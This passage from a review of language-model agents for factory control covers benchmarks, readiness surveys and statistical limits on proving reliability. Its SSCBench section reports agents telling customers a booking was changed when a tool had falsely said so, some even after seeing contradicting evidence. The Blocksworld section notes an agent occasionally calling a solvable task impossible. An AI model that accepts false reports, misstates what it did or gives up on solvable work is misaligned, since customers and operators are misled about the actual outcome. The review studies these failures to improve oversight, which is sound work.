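| Qwen2 72B | 70% | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65% | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 53% | 3% |

GPT-4o scored 81 percent overall. It got all the routine cases right, which a fixed program could also handle, but only 13 of the 32 unexpected ones. The second result matters more because unexpected events are the main reason to use an agent. Qwen2 7B, one of the smallest models, did best on the unexpected cases although it was weak on the routine ones, and the researchers do not explain why.

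The scoring was strict because only one command counted as correct. In one case, when a conveyor failed to move forward, the correct command was to alert a supervisor, but a model ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. A human operator might have tried the same, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. But running a jammed conveyor backwards can damage a part, and a factory may well prefer the alert.

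The researchers then trained the models further on their recorded cases. Afterward, GPT-4o got all 100 right, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 37 to 96 percent. But the paper mentions no cases kept back for testing, so the models had probably already received the correct answers during training, including those for the 32 unexpected cases. The results therefore show that a model can learn a machine's known responses, which is useful for repetitive work, but not how it would handle a new event.

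Xia and colleagues conclude that a system with less than 100 percent accuracy is not reliable enough to control the machines directly. They suggest using it to propose actions for a supervisor to approve.

### The Blocksworld benchmark

The Stuttgart results are hard to compare with other groups' results because few researchers have the same machines. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a test that anybody can run. The agent controls a simulated gripper and has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. It can hold only one block at a time, lift only the top block of a stack, and build stacks in only a limited number of places.

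The agent works through MCP tools. It can look up the rules and the current state, check a plan without moving anything, and then pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 scenarios, ten in each of five categories, and ran each scenario once:

| Category | Solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: no block has to move out of the way | 80% | 76 s | $0.08 |
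| Detours: some blocks have to move out of the way first | 70% | 290 s | $0.30 |
| Impossible: the agent should recognise that no solution exists | 100% | 125 s | $0.08 |
| Extra rule: no block may rest on a smaller one | 70% | 732 s | $0.50 |
| Hidden blocks: only the top two in each stack have visible names | 60% | 676 s | $0.63 |

The agent failed 12 of the 40 solvable scenarios even though it could check its plans beforehand. This may be partly because the checking tool confirms only that each move is allowed, and allowed moves can still end in the wrong pattern. The agent also sometimes stopped too early or broke a rule while carrying out its plan. When some blocks were hidden, it called tools with the wrong block names.

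The perfect score on impossible tasks calls for some caution, because an agent that gave up easily would also do well there, and this agent occasionally declared a solvable task impossible. The differences between the other categories are also uncertain, because each had only ten scenarios. A score of 80 percent could reflect a true rate from 49 to 94 percent, and a score of 60 percent could reflect a true rate from 31 to 83 percent.

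The simulated gripper never drops a block, and the stacks never collapse. Jobs and colleagues suggest adding such faults in a later version. They also designed the simulation so that conventional planning software can attempt the same tasks, but they report results only for the agent. A factory choosing between the two would need that comparison to know what it would gain from the language model. The version of o3 they used dates from April 2025, so current models may do much better.

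### How close are these systems to regular use?

In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 2,341 publications and selected 88 that described an actual application or case study. To find out how far industrial agents had progressed, they rated each one on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system in operation).

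Of the 88 publications, 66 (75 percent) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover laboratory tests and demonstrations, and another 14 were at lower levels. Only eight (9.1 percent) were at levels 7 to 9, and some of those may not have been in regular use, because level 7 is still a prototype. Just 19 of the 88 publications dealt with production and manufacturing control. The others covered areas such as power grids, circuit design and logistics.

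These figures may understate industrial use. The literature search ended on 8 September 2025, and Henkel and colleagues point out that companies often have little reason to publish a system that works, or may want to keep it confidential. But more recent reviews describe similar gaps. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) lists nine manufacturing applications, and researchers had evaluated eight only in simulation. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from October, still names insufficient reliability in autonomous decisions as a major challenge.

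The 88 publications mentioned limitations 308 times in total. These were the most common:

| Limitation | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Results may not carry over to other conditions or real plants | 44 |
| Invented or unstable output | 33 |
| Poor or scarce data | 33 |
| Computing cost and delay | 29 |
| Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt | 22 |
| Difficulty connecting to existing systems | 20 |
| Misused tools or commands that cannot run | 17 |
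| Privacy and security | 16 |

Henkel and colleagues warn that a limitation can be decisive even if few researchers mention it. Tool misuse is among the least mentioned, but on a machine it could do more harm than a slow answer. Only 30 of the 88 publications gave evidence that their system could cope with disturbances.

Practitioners describe similar obstacles. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies. The interviewees needed agents that could handle enough context and work well with their company's own material. They also needed a way to approve tools whose output varies, and protection for confidential data. At four of the companies, experimental systems could already do more than those in production use. The interviews were about agents that help write industrial software, which an engineer can review before it runs. Varying output is probably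 a bigger obstacle when an agent operates a machine directly.

A factory that already uses an agent could provide much better evidence than a laboratory. It would need to publish how many orders the agent handled, how often a person had to step in, and how many faulty parts inspection later found. If the factory left out the interventions, an agent whose operators kept correcting it would look reliable.

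### What the tests leave out

*Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of industry agents, finds that most successes come from purely digital settings and that common performance measures do not match industry's demand for reliability. A laboratory test can omit several conditions that an agent would face in a factory.

Many agents use a model on a supplier's servers, and the supplier can update or withdraw it. Jobs and colleagues named the exact version of o3 they tested, so other researchers at least know what the results apply to. A factory that has spent three weeks on 3,000 test runs has to decide whether those runs still count after each model update or change to the prompt, tools or harness.

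The model has to interpret sensor readings that fluctuate. In their 2023 test, Xia and colleagues left live operating data out of the prompt because the model had difficulty with changing numbers. But tests can include this problem. The simulated coating machine in Yanguas-Gil's review added noise to its readings and reduced their precision.

A simulation can also pause until the model responds, but a real conveyor keeps moving. In Blocksworld, the agent took more than 12 minutes on average in scenarios with an extra rule, and nothing went wrong in the meantime. For manufacturing, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture* calls it an open question whether a language model in a control loop can respond in under a second. A slow network would add to the delay.

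Rare faults may never occur during a test. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, a test of 3,000 orders has about a 26 percent chance of including it. Engineers can cause the fault on purpose, but only if they have thought of it.

Short tests also miss problems that build up over time. Jobs and colleagues cleared the agent's memory before every task, but on a real line, tools wear out, sensors drift and an agent may carry old information from one order to the next. Even failures that occur at a constant rate are easy to miss in a short trial. If a line fills 100 orders a day and one in 1,000 fails, a failure occurs about every ten days, and a one-day trial has a 90 percent chance of finding none.

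### Could the agent have noticed the fault?

Suppose a researcher breaks a drill bit to test whether an agent notices, but the agent has no tool that measures the hole. No model could pass this test, so a failure is evidence about the sensors, not the agent. If the agent has a probe but never uses it, it failed to check. If it reads the probe, finds no hole and still reports a finished part, it ignored the evidence. These failures need different remedies, but a single failure rate combines them.

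*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated them in 1,191 runs with simulated retail and airline software. It included a fault only if the agent could find contrary evidence before relying on the false information. In one kind of fault, the airline's tool reported that it had changed a booking when it had not. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again.

In 101 of 141 runs with this fault, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In only 17 of those runs had it already received evidence that contradicted the report. In 27 it read the booking afterwards, and in 57 it never read it. Most of the failures therefore came from not checking in time. But in 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence beforehand, it still accepted the false report at the end.

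Whether agents reread the booking depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not reread it in any of its 30. The interface also mattered. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged rereading, agents reread the booking in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

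The study by He and colleagues also shows how hard it is to count such failures automatically. It compared several automatic methods with human reviewers' judgements. One of the best methods found the exact step at which an agent first relied on the false information in only 51 percent of cases. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had met a fault but not relied on it. A factory that uses a language model to search its logs for failures should therefore have people check a sample.

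### Would better models solve the problem?

There is good evidence that better models make these agents more reliable. Yanguas-Gil describes a test of nine models in the same simple agent for a coating machine. Most models made the right tool call every time when the request named the gases to use. Requests that named only the desired material were harder because the model had to work out the gases itself. On these, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 out of 1, GPT-4o 0.72 and o3 0.96. The Stuttgart and Blocksworld results come from older models, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

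Newer models do not always do better, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 on the same requests, below the 0.85 of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Models generally did worse with processes that rarely appear in the scientific literature and with chemistry that seems counterintuitive. They could have the same trouble with a factory's own unusual process.

Tests of the newest models on industrial tasks are starting to appear. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) describes runs from September and October 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and other models. The agents predicted the condition of machines from data but did not operate them. Runs with the strongest agent took 32 minutes on average. Two independent audits reproduced the main scores to within 0.01. The same check would also be useful for tests of machine control.

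Some factories may not be able to use the strongest models. Sending live production data to an outside supplier can reveal trade secrets, and *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* describes GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 as too large to run on a plant's own hardware. A factory that keeps its data in-house would have to rely on smaller models, at least for now.

The opposing view is that interfaces, sensors and proof are now the main limits. Henkel and colleagues conclude that many systems "are not limited by the underlying FM alone" (FM means foundation model, a category that includes language models), but also by the engineering needed to carry out and monitor actions reliably. The booking experiment supports this conclusion. When one cue was removed from the interface, every agent relied on the false report as often or more often, although the models hadn't changed. If nothing measures whether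 a hole exists, a better model can at most warn that the answer is unknown.

Both views are partly right because they apply to different failures. A better model is likely to help when the agent has the information it needs but draws the wrong conclusion, as in GPT-4o's 19 wrong answers to unexpected events. It helps much less when the information is missing or arrives too late.

Proving reliability is a separate difficulty, because even a perfect model would need about 3,000 successful runs to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. One could object that no factory demands this of a new employee. Factories rely on supervision and inspection to limit the damage from mistakes, and they could do the same with an agent.

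This would also reduce the number of test orders needed. Suppose a factory wants no more than one undetected bad part in 2,000. Testing the whole line directly would take about 6,000 orders without such a part. Instead, the factory could test the agent and the inspection separately. About 300 orders without a failure would show that the agent fails less than 1 percent of the time, and catching all of 59 defective parts would show that inspection misses less than 5 percent of defects. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, with at least 90 percent confidence that both limits hold.

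The multiplication is valid only if the 59 parts have the kinds of defects that the agent causes. An inspection that reliably finds rough edges may miss a smooth hole in the wrong place. If the agent and the inspection both use the diameter from the same wrong work order, every bad part will pass inspection.
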